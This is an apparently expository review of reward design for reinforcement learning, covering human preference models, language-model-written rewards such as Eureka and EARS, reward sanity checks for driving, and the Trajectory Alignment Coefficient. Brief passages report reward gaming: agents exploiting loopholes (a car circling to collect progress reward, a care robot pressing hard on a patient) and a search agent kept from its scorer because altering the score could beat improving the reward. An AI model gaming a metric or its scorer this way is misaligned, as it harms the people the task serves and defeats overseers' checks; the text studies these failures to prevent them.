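Most methods that learn from clips assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. But people may also consider where the agent ends up. Suppose a delivery van loses a point per move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination, which is four moves away. In clip A, it makes three moves towards the destination. In clip B, it collects two coins and ends five moves from the destination.

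| | Clip A | Clip B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | −3 | −1 |
| Most it can still earn | 49 | 45 |
| Best possible total | 46 | 44 |

Clip B has the higher partial return, but someone who wants the van to make its delivery would probably choose A. The regret model predicts that choice. If V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, and moves have no random effects, the regret of a clip is

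regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

The van could have earned 46 from the start, so clip A has a regret of 0 and clip B has a regret of 2. If the expert prefers A, an algorithm that assumes partial return will wrongly infer that coins are worth less than they are. It will learn nothing about the penalty for a move, because both clips contain three moves.

The two models agree when the trajectories start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, which is a good reason to compare whole trips where possible. When chance is involved, they can disagree. For example, if a driver runs a red light without consequence, the trip has a high return but also high regret, because the decision was a bad one. A third model, change in expected return, includes both what actually happened and the prospects at the end, so the driver's good luck raises the trip's score.

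*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires people to know or estimate how good the best available action would have been, which may be unrealistic in complicated tasks. The paper proposes a model between partial return and regret.

### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried changing how people answer instead of changing the model, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They recruited people online and taught them the rules and rewards of a delivery game like the one above, so that the researchers knew what each model would predict. Participants then compared pairs of short clips, most three moves long.

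The researchers tried three interventions. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, taught people to calculate it and judge by it, or changed only the wording of the question. Control groups got neither the numbers nor the lessons. In the wording experiments, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret. The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended model.

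| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention, control) | Match in control group | Match with intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Lessons | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Lessons | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Lessons, then a different game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
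| Lessons, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New wording | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New wording | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New wording, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the numbers worked for both the partial return and regret models, but practitioners can't do this in practice because it requires the reward function they are trying to find. Lessons also worked for both models within the same game, but carried over to a new game only for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who had learned to calculate regret were too tired to apply it in a second game. Those people reported more difficulty focusing, but their control group already matched the regret model fairly well, which left less room for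 improvement. Changing the wording had a significant effect on these match rates only for partial return.

Closer agreement usually led to better reward functions too, as measured by how often an agent trained on them behaved almost perfectly. The exception was the group that took lessons in partial return and stayed with the same game. Most of its clips were the same length. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes the partial returns of equal-length clips by the same amount, so comparing them gives no information about the constant, even though the constant can determine whether the agent finishes the task or wanders forever. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early. A practitioner who uses clips should include some comparisons like these.

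The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each group's roughly 500 answers in the lessons experiments came from only ten people, and the significance tests treated those answers as independent. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor comprehension or inattention, including 19 of 49 in the first lessons experiment and 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment. In the first lessons experiment, they excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 who learned about regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their lessons.

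The whole approach is also open to the objection that it reshapes the expert to suit the tool. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave people's underlying reward function alone and change only how people express it. That is plausible in a game where the researchers supplied the rewards, but a driver has no such list, and nobody could check whether lessons had changed what the driver wanted. Participants also had doubts about one of the rules. Those who learned to judge by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for those who learned to judge by regret.

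A practitioner can still reasonably tell a driver whether to judge the decisions or the results, because "Which do you prefer?" leaves that unclear. But telling the driver to ignore where the car is heading, because the algorithm can't take it into account, discards part of the preference. In the control groups with no random moves, people's choices already matched regret more often than partial return, so a practitioner could start with a model closer to how people judge, or show the driver whole trips, before trying to retrain the driver.

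## Using a language model to write the reward

A language model can do the practitioner's job by writing the reward function as code from a description of the task, or the driver's job by picking the better of two trips. Some systems use a language model for both, and a person supplies only a page of text.

### Searching for reward code

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to judge an agent's behaviour. After each run, a program described the behaviour in words and asked GPT-3 whether that behaviour matched what the user wanted. The agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Eureka (2023) instead has a language model write the reward code. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), it samples 16 candidate rewards per round, trains a policy on each in a simulator, and gives the model statistics on every reward term before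 the next round. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka builds each round on the single best candidate. Later systems keep a population or a tree of candidates, and the newest let an AI agent plan its own search. Eureka has become a baseline, and *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reruns a small version of it with GPT-6 Astra.

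All of these searches need some way to tell which candidate is best. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, write the problem as

R* = arg max F(A(R))

Here A(R) is the policy that results from training on reward R, and F is the task metric. The search varies R, but someone has to supply F first. F is easy to specify when a robot hand has to open a door. For a car trip, F would have to include how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid one hard stop, which is what the practitioner was trying to learn from the driver. The searches therefore automate the trial and error that practitioners use to make a reward learnable, but practitioners still have to talk to the expert.

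Li and colleagues found that a scripted search wastes most of its work. On seven manipulation tasks, 77% of its 684 candidate rewards neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their language model agent instead keeps every candidate, learning curve and error message, along with its own notes, and chooses which to consult. With the same number of training runs, its rewards raised success on ten manipulation tasks 29.9% above the older methods' average. The agent cannot access the program that scores the candidates, which is sensible because changing the score could be easier than improving the reward.

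A language model can also set the weights if the expert states requirements as numbers. In *ERFSL*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one reward term per requirement and adjust the weights after reading the training logs. When they made one weight 500 times too large, GPT-4o needed 5.2 rounds on average to meet the requirements again. Constrained reinforcement learning does much the same thing using Lagrange multipliers instead of a language model.

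*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests more recent models, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. The searches improved the trained policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own rewards. Across four methods and ten manipulation tasks, the best reward moved significantly closer in 1 of 40 cases and further away in 10. This is not necessarily a fault, because different rewards can produce equally good behaviour, but a domain expert who reads the code for the best reward may not recognise the task in it.

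A stronger model also doesn't make up for a metric that leaves something out. In one simulated care task, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did badly on the benchmark's separate score for what patients prefer.

Some methods, such as the one in *RDA* (2026), do not need a task metric. *RDA* uses a vision-language model to split the instruction into subtasks and rate images of the agent at work. In the tests with Claude Opus 5, this method was less consistent on care tasks and humanoid robots, perhaps because images do not show how hard a robot is pressing.

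Good results in a simulator may not carry over to a real machine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a four-legged robot trained with a reward Eureka had found in simulation did not walk at all in the real world. The model that wrote the reward had received no safety instruction, and training had not varied physical conditions such as friction. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, adds a safety instruction and varies these conditions during training.

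### Replacing the expert as well

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Emma Brunskill, presents Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that designs the reward without a task metric or any training runs. EARS first chooses what to measure and then learns the weights from comparisons, which is broadly the order that Shi and Knox recommend.

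In the first stage, one copy of Google's Gemini 3 plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list the objectives people might have, drop any that the available observations can't measure, and write a short Python function for each of the rest. For a task about pandemic lockdowns, the resulting terms might include the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The model also estimates the range of each term's total over a whole run. A term that lies between 0 and 1 at each step could total anywhere from 0 to 192 over 192 steps, but a term that records whether a patient died totals only 0 or 1.

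In the second stage, a program generates many trajectories by picking a random total for each term within its range. For each question, it selects the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still possible. The two trajectories differ in at most two terms, so they are easier to compare. One version assumes that answers contain no mistakes, and another uses the Bradley–Terry model.

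In the error-free version, disagreement is the gap between the highest and lowest difference in return that the remaining weights allow, provided some of those weights favour each trajectory. Suppose the practitioner already knows that a hard stop is worth between 2 and 5 minutes to the driver, and call that value w. Three possible questions show how the rule works:

| Trip A | Trip B | Cost of A minus cost of B | Disagreement |
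| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes, one hard stop | 23.5 minutes, none | w − 3.5, from −1.5 to 1.5 | 3 |
| 20 minutes, one hard stop | 30 minutes, none | w − 10, from −8 to −5 | 0 |
| 20 minutes, ten hard stops | 69 minutes, none | 10w − 49, from −29 to 1 | 30 |

The rule correctly rejects the second question, because trip A scores higher under every possible w. But it ranks the third question above the first, although the first would halve the range and the third would probably only rule out values above 4.9. The rule favours large differences between trips, wherever the dividing line falls. This may be one reason EARS asks so many more questions than the cutting-plane methods.

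### How well EARS recovered known rewards

The researchers tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Two target rewards from earlier research stood in for what a stakeholder wants in each task. The score is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 if the learned reward ranks trajectories exactly as the target does, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

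The main alternative was direct prompting, in which Gemini 3 wrote the whole reward function. It received either no description of the objectives, a realistic description like one a careful stakeholder might write, or a detailed description. Language models wrote both kinds of description from the target, and the model that wrote the detailed one saw the target's code. For EARS, Gemini 3 used the same description to answer each comparison three times, and the majority answer was used.

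| Target reward | Realistic description, direct prompting | Realistic description, EARS | Detailed description, direct prompting | Detailed description, EARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockdown: illness, strictness and stability | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health risk and dose | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: financial cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps and smoothness | 0.27 | About 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
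| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The sixth target adds a penalty for tightening a lockdown when infections are low. EARS scored 0.32 on it when given the detailed description, and direct prompting scored at most 0.14. Neither scored above 0.43 when given the realistic description.

EARS made a large difference on only one of the five targets in the table, health risk and insulin. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the direct-prompting runs for that target varied widely. Their average was 0.27 with a standard error of 0.29, compared with 0.85 and a standard error of 0.10 for EARS. Neither method produced a usable reward for the traffic target with several objectives, and EARS did worse than direct prompting when given the realistic description.

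A high score also shows only that a method recovered the target, which may not be a good one. Few patients, for example, would choose the financial target for insulin, which penalises low blood sugar and death but puts no direct penalty on high blood sugar.

### Why a detailed description was not enough

With direct prompting, describing the objectives helped on simpler targets. On the traffic target for average speed, the score rose from 0.67 with no description to 0.94 with the realistic one and 1.00 with the detailed one. On the insulin target for health risk, Gemini 3 scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one, but these scores are indistinguishable with only three runs each.

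The targets themselves suggest an explanation. Let x be the share of the population that is infected, critically ill or dead. The extra penalty in the sixth target applies when the rules tighten by one level and x is below 0.005:

penalty = 10 × (1 − x/0.005)²

If nobody is infected, tightening the rules by one level reduces the reward by 10 points, as much as 100 steps at the strictest level of lockdown. The penalty falls to 2.5 points if 0.25% of people are infected, and disappears at 0.5%. The detailed description correctly explains how the penalty trades off against illness, but the only guidance on when it applies is that the infection rate is "negligible or very low". A model given this description has to guess both the threshold and how the penalty shrinks as infections rise, and a badly guessed penalty could outweigh everything else in the reward. The other lockdown target has the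 same formula without this penalty, and direct prompting with the detailed description scored 0.58 on it.

The insulin target has a similar problem. Its health penalty is zero at a blood glucose of about 139 mg/dL and reaches 25 points at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. The detailed description mentions a "non-linear transformation" and a target range but gives no numbers for either.

Both descriptions are precise about trade-offs but vague about the shape of the reward function. A stronger model might guess the shape better, but it still couldn't read a number that the description leaves out, and a stakeholder who knew the number could have told the practitioner. Comparing outcomes is easier for stakeholders than specifying numbers. For example, a doctor who couldn't write the glucose formula can probably say which of two weeks of readings is worse.

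It is unclear whether the comparisons alone explain EARS's better scores, because EARS also included a structured discussion about what to measure and made far more calls to the model. A fairer test, which the researchers did not try, would have Gemini 3 set weights directly on the terms from the first stage. The terms clearly matter, since EARS's scores on the insulin targets fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07 when it compared raw observations instead.

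Those scores come from a second set of tests, which used the target reward instead of Gemini 3 to answer the comparisons. EARS used either 1,000 answers without mistakes or 2,000 with some random error. With the 2,000, it scored 0.73 on the sixth target, compared with 0.32 when Gemini 3 answered from the detailed description. The terms could therefore represent most of that target, and the lower score with Gemini 3 came mainly from its answers. On the insulin targets, Gemini 3's answers led to better scores than the error-prone answers from the target reward.

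This second set of tests somewhat favored EARS. The target rewards can't score invented totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the target's ranking of real trajectories, then graded EARS on those same trajectories.

No people took part in any of the tests. At 15 seconds per comparison, 1,000 comparisons would take a person more than four hours and 2,000 more than eight, whereas participants in the heart transplant trial needed 40 comparisons on average. The researchers ask whether stakeholders could reason sensibly about invented trajectories that may be physically impossible. They judged the rewards only by their rankings of trajectories and trained no agents on them, so they can't say whether an agent would find a loophole.

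### Language models in public health planning

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) describes work with ARMMAN, an Indian charity that promotes preventive care for pregnant mothers. ARMMAN's health workers can call only some of the mothers it serves, so it chooses whom to call with a restless bandit, a model in which each person's situation keeps changing whether or not anyone calls. If the charity's priorities change, someone has to change the reward. In the paper's method, a person states the new priority in ordinary language and Google's Gemini Pro turns it into reward code. Gemini Pro then revises the code using simulation results that show which mothers would get calls. The researchers demonstrated the method only in simulation.

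A reward that follows an official's latest request may neglect the programme's purpose. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with Eureka, the Decision-Language Model and similar methods, and try to prevent it in their own system. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading some rural health posts to offer services such as childbirth care. The base objective is to maximise the number of people within two hours' walk of an upgraded post. Planners also have advice that is hard to put into a formula, for example about terrain or local politics.

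The system first uses an ordinary algorithm to pick sites one at a time, each time adding the site that brings in the most new people. The language model then reads the advice and moves one or two facilities from one district to another. The algorithm chooses sites again, mostly within the model's district totals, and the model gets a report on what changed. This cycle repeats several times. The system doesn't use reinforcement learning, and the language model doesn't write a reward.

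Two settings, α and β, protect the base objective. The algorithm guards a share α of the picks. On a guarded pick, it follows the language model's choice of districts only if the best site in those districts would reach at least a fraction β of the people that the best site anywhere would. Trabelsi and colleagues give an example in which the model assigns all three facilities to district 1 and β is 0.5. For the first pick, the best site in district 1 adds 4 units of coverage and the best site in district 2 adds 10. Since 4 is less than half of 10, the algorithm places the facility in district 2 instead. The other two picks are unguarded and go to district 1.

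Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final plan S always satisfies

coverage(S) ≥ (1 − e^(−αβ)) × best possible coverage

When α and β are both 1, the plan is guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible coverage. With β at 1, the guarantee falls to 39% when α is 0.5 and to 0% when α is 0. Like the check that Lee and colleagues put on shaped rewards, the guarantee sets a minimum for the main objective and leaves the rest to the advice. In tests on three Ethiopian regions, raising α generally increased coverage and reduced agreement with the advice. Trabelsi and colleagues also report that the guarantee held when they compared two ways of giving the model feedback, but they had set α to 0 for that comparison, so any plan would have met it.

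Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the "expert advice" used in the experiments, which consisted of 20 sentences written as if from four experts, with deliberate contradictions. It also wrote the function that scored how well each plan followed the advice, and a smaller Gemini model adjusted the plans. One author works at the Ethiopian Public Health Institute, and the paper thanks two Ministry of Health officials for their advice, but no health planners rated the plans in the experiments. A high score therefore shows that the smaller model followed Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice, as measured by a function that Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote.

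## Testing a reward function against the expert's judgement

A driver can often judge which of two trips went better without knowing how many points to deduct for a hard stop. A practitioner can use such judgements to test a reward function before training an agent on it, by calculating the return of each trip and checking that the better trip has the higher return. Knox knows of no more powerful way to find misalignment in a reward function.

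### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues applied this comparison, along with seven other sanity checks, to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus a few from venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to their authors for details the papers left out.

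| Check | What the practitioner looks for | What the driving papers showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how the agent acts, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers had shaped rewards, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed whether the shaping was safe |
| Preference order | A trip that everyone considers worse but that scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
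| Risk tolerance | A gamble that scores higher than a safe option people would choose | All 9 rewards tolerated more crashes than drunk teenagers have |
| Loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that earn reward | No disastrous ones, but one car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing outcomes | Things people care about that the reward leaves out | All 10 rewards left out at least one |
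| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that measure the same thing | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that only serve to improve an agent's results | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | A missing reward term, discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing one of the others is only a warning. A domain expert can help most with preferences, risk and missing outcomes, because these depend on knowing what makes a good trip.

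Checking for loopholes usually requires a trained agent. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that contains an unwanted habit, changing it as little as possible to remove the habit, and comparing the returns of the two versions. For example, if a car keeps circling a block to collect reward for progress, the practitioner can compare its trip with the same trip without the extra laps. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

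*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. It argues that driving is too complex for anyone to do all of these checks by hand, and proposes building on programs that automatically generate critical traffic scenarios. These programs could supply unusual trips to compare, but a person would still have to judge which was better.

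### Crashing or staying parked

To check whether ten reward functions matched stakeholders' preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car. They had enough information to estimate both returns for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

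Rewards for progress make this mistake easy. In an example from Knox's slides, a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing has a return of 3, while the parked car has a return of 0. The slides also list some of the published rewards. Min and colleagues (2019) gave a car up to 1 point per step for speed and took away 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash. Wang and colleagues (2020) took away 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time, so a car that never sets off can lose as much at the end as one that crashes.

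Knox and colleagues left discounting out of these calculations, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would have made the crashes look even less serious, because a crash comes after the rewards for progress.

The other two rewards put the trips in the right order, so the researchers tested them with gambles. They calculated the probability of a safe trip, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

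G(parked) = p × G(safe trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If the car's chance of a safe trip is above p, driving scores higher than staying parked. To compare p with human driving, they converted it into a distance:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of safe trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the trip that ends in a crash halfway.

One of the two rewards, by Isele and colleagues (2018), gives 1 point for crossing an intersection and takes away 10 for a collision. Ignoring a small penalty per step, p is 10/11, so driving scores higher than staying put as long as the car crashes on fewer than one crossing in 11. That threshold is about one crash per 10.5 crossing lengths driven.

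Under all nine rewards, a car could crash as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US, by the researchers' estimate, and still score higher by driving than by parking. Even under the strictest reward, driving could score higher at 2,000 times that crash rate. The estimate is rough, because the researchers simply multiplied the age group's crash rate by 37 to allow for alcohol, but no plausible error would close such a large gap.

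A practical objection to harsher penalties is that an agent crashes often when it starts learning, so a large enough penalty for crashing may teach it to stay parked and never get any practice. Knox and colleagues reply that the definition of the task shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Another option is to start with a small collision penalty, as a temporary form of shaping, and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

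A harsh penalty can also shrink during training, because some learning programs clip rewards to a fixed range. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If the range is −1 to 1, the reward for a collision becomes −1, and driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips. An expert could approve the original numbers without knowing that the agent trains on different ones.

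### Measuring agreement with a ranking

A practitioner can't use a pass-or-fail check to tell whether a revised reward is closer to what the expert wants. Muslimani and colleagues raise this objection to the checks in *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*, a 2024 paper by Knox and James MacGlashan. Some other measures give a degree of agreement, but they compare the reward with a correct one, which the practitioner doesn't have.

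The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) compares the reward with an expert's ranking instead. The expert ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and a program ranks the same set by expected return. The program then goes through the pairs and calculates

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

- P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order.
- Q is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders.
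- X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward.
- Y is the number of pairs that tie only in the expert's ranking.

This is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. A score of 0.8 then means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. The expert doesn't have to compare every pair, but the method assumes that the expert's preferences don't form a cycle.

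The driving example had four options: a safe trip (10), staying parked (0), a crash (−50) and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a crash. They make six pairs, and the reward disagrees with most people on only one, because it puts the gamble above staying parked. The score is therefore (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Making the crash worse removes the disagreement:

| Return for a crash | Expected return of the gamble | TAC | Driving beats parking if the risk of a crash is below |
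| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 | 16.7% |
| −90 | 0 | 0.91 | 10% |
| −100 | −1 | 1 | 9.1% |
| −1,000 | −91 | 1 | 1% |
| −1,000,000 | −99,991 | 1 | 0.001% |

At −90, the gamble ties with staying parked, so the score is 5/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91. At −100, the reward ranks all four options correctly, for a perfect score. But an agent that crashes on one trip in 12 would still get more reward on average by driving than by staying parked. The last three rewards have the same score, although the tolerated risk is about 9,000 times as high under the first of them as under the last.

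The score covers only the cases that the expert has ranked. Suppose the practitioner adds a fifth option, a gamble with a one-in-twenty chance of a crash. If a crash returns −100, the gamble has an expected return of 4.5, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while the expert ranks it below. Five options make ten pairs, and getting this one wrong lowers the score from 1 to 0.8.

The practitioner should therefore ask about risks close to the highest the driver would accept. A reward function that ranks a small risk of a crash below staying parked will also rank every larger risk below staying parked, so one gamble near the driver's limit is more informative than several far riskier ones. If the limit is one crash in 100,000 trips, two gambles just above and below it would put the return for a crash close to −1,000,000. People may find it hard to rank such small risks, so accident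 statistics like those Knox and colleagues used may be a better guide.

TAC also weights every disagreement equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward function that ranked a crash just above staying parked and ordered every other pair correctly would score 0.97. The practitioner should check which pairs are wrong before relying on a high score.

### Shaping after the expert has approved the ranking

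Once the reward matches an expert's ranking, the practitioner may still need to add shaping so that the agent can learn. Over an infinite discounted trajectory, potential-based shaping only subtracts the starting state's potential from the return, so trajectories from the same start keep their order. TAC depends only on the order, so it doesn't change, and the practitioner doesn't need a new ranking from the expert.

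Shaping can change the order if the trajectories start in different places. Suppose a trip from the suburbs returns 6 and a trip from the city centre returns 5, and the potentials of the starting points are 4 and 1. After shaping, the returns are 2 and 4, so the city-centre trip ranks higher.

It can also change if the runs are short, because the potential of the final state then counts as well. Over T steps, from a starting state s₀ to a final state s_T, shaping changes the return by

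γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With γ = 0.99, about 13% of the final state's potential is left after 200 steps, and about 90% after ten. Shaping therefore changes the returns of trajectories that end in different places by different amounts. An expert who compares short clips of driving may agree with a reward before shaping and disagree with it afterwards. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends avoids this, but it is harder to do for a clip that stops mid-trip.

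### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps practitioners. The 11 participants had all done reinforcement learning research, and each session took about 90 minutes. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, in which the agent has to drink before it can eat. Participants received a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences.

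They chose under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with each reward's TAC as well, and with TAC plus a chart showing where the rankings differed. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task than agents trained on the other.

| | Rewards only | With TAC | With TAC and chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
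| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant, but the reduction in time was not. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which the expert would have to do in a real project. Three participants chose perfectly without TAC, while six did no better than chance.

Eight of the 11 liked the version with the chart best. One said the chart showed exactly which trajectories the reward had ranked correctly. Two liked the version with only TAC least, because a single number gave too little detail.

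No expert took part in the study. The researchers produced the "expert" ranking with the task metric, the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and used the same metric to decide which choices were successful. A real expert would probably have ranked some trajectories inconsistently and might have cared about things the metric doesn't measure. The study therefore shows that practitioners can make good use of a correct ranking, but not whether experts would supply one.

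The choices were also fairly easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two of 200 steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for agents trained on the better one. All 11 worse rewards gave points for being hungry but not thirsty, the mistake that kept P25's agent at the water. A practitioner who knew about that mistake could have chosen correctly without TAC.

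Twelve trajectories may be enough to score a reward function roughly. The researchers scored 54 reward functions with small sets of trajectories and again with a set of 1,200. The average rank correlation with the 1,200-trajectory scores was 0.83 for sets of 12, 0.93 for sets of 25 and 0.98 for sets of 100. The improvement from 12 to 25 seems worth doubling the expert's work.

These figures depend on choosing varied trajectories. The researchers took four runs each from the low, middle and high ranges of performance, and used the task metric both to train the agents and to sort their runs. A practitioner without a task metric would need another source of variety, such as agents briefly trained on several different rewards. The researchers also fixed the agent's starting square and the positions of food and water so that potential-based shaping couldn't affect the scores.

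### Tuning eight weights

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners had to set the weights themselves for Lunar Lander, a simulation where a spacecraft should land between two flags. Four of the eight weights applied to changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact. The other four applied to side engine use, main engine use, crashes and safe landings.

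One author played the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the returns of both clips in each pair and could check whether the expert's choice scored higher. Six participants also saw TAC, and the other five were the control group.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. On average, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group that saw TAC and 20% for the control group. The TAC group also reported a lower workload (2.8 against 4.1 out of 7). But tuning was still slow, since participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with TAC and 50 without it.

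| TAC of final reward | Group | Runs that landed on the pad | Adjustments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.81 | Saw TAC | 99% | 89 |
| 0.76 | Saw TAC | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | Saw TAC | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | Saw TAC | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | Control | 0% | 8 |
| 0.64 | Control | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | Saw TAC | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | Control | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | Saw TAC | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | Control | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | Control | 0% | 79 |

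The three lowest scores seem to come from sign errors. One participant rewarded the lander for crashing, and the other two rewarded it for moving away from the pad. None of their agents landed on the pad. TAC is good at exposing mistakes like these, although one of the three submitted a faulty reward despite seeing its score.

For rewards in the middle of the table, TAC is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do. A reward with a score of 0.62 produced agents that always landed on the pad, while one with 0.68 produced agents that never did. The participant who scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward may describe the task fairly well but be too sparse to learn from. TAC can't detect that problem because it measures how a reward ranks finished trajectories, not how easily an agent can learn to produce good ones.

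The comparison between groups is fragile. All of the control group's 20% came from one participant, whose agents landed on the pad 99% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.04 is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. Both groups also saw the returns for each pair, so the study tested only the benefit of summarising those returns in one number.

The author who judged the clips builds such agents, and so is not much like a doctor or a driver. Still, the author saw no rewards or measurements while judging, and had preferences that a count of landings would miss. For example, of two failed landings, the author preferred the one that crashed quickly to the one that hovered first and wasted fuel.

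### Learning the weights by maximising agreement

A program could raise the score instead of a person, but TAC itself gives it little to work with. The score changes only when a pair switches order or becomes tied, so a small change to the weights usually has no effect. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, which changes smoothly:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

Here y is 1 if the expert prefers trajectory A and −1 if the expert prefers B. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. The program searches for the reward function that minimizes 1 − Soft-TAC. As α grows, each pair's contribution approaches 1 or −1, so Soft-TAC approaches TAC as long as there are no ties.

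The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss from the Bradley–Terry model. The two methods differ most when an answer strongly contradicts the current weights. The table shows how much each loss changes for a small change in the gap in return between the chosen and rejected trajectories, with α = 1. This determines how strongly the answer affects the weights.

| Return of chosen trajectory minus rejected one | Pull with cross-entropy | Pull with Soft-TAC |
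| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| −6 | 1.00 | Almost 0 |

A careless click keeps pulling the weights in the wrong direction under cross-entropy, but it has almost no influence under Soft-TAC once the other answers have moved the weights far enough the other way. The drawback of Soft-TAC is that correct answers can also lose their influence if the weights start out badly wrong.

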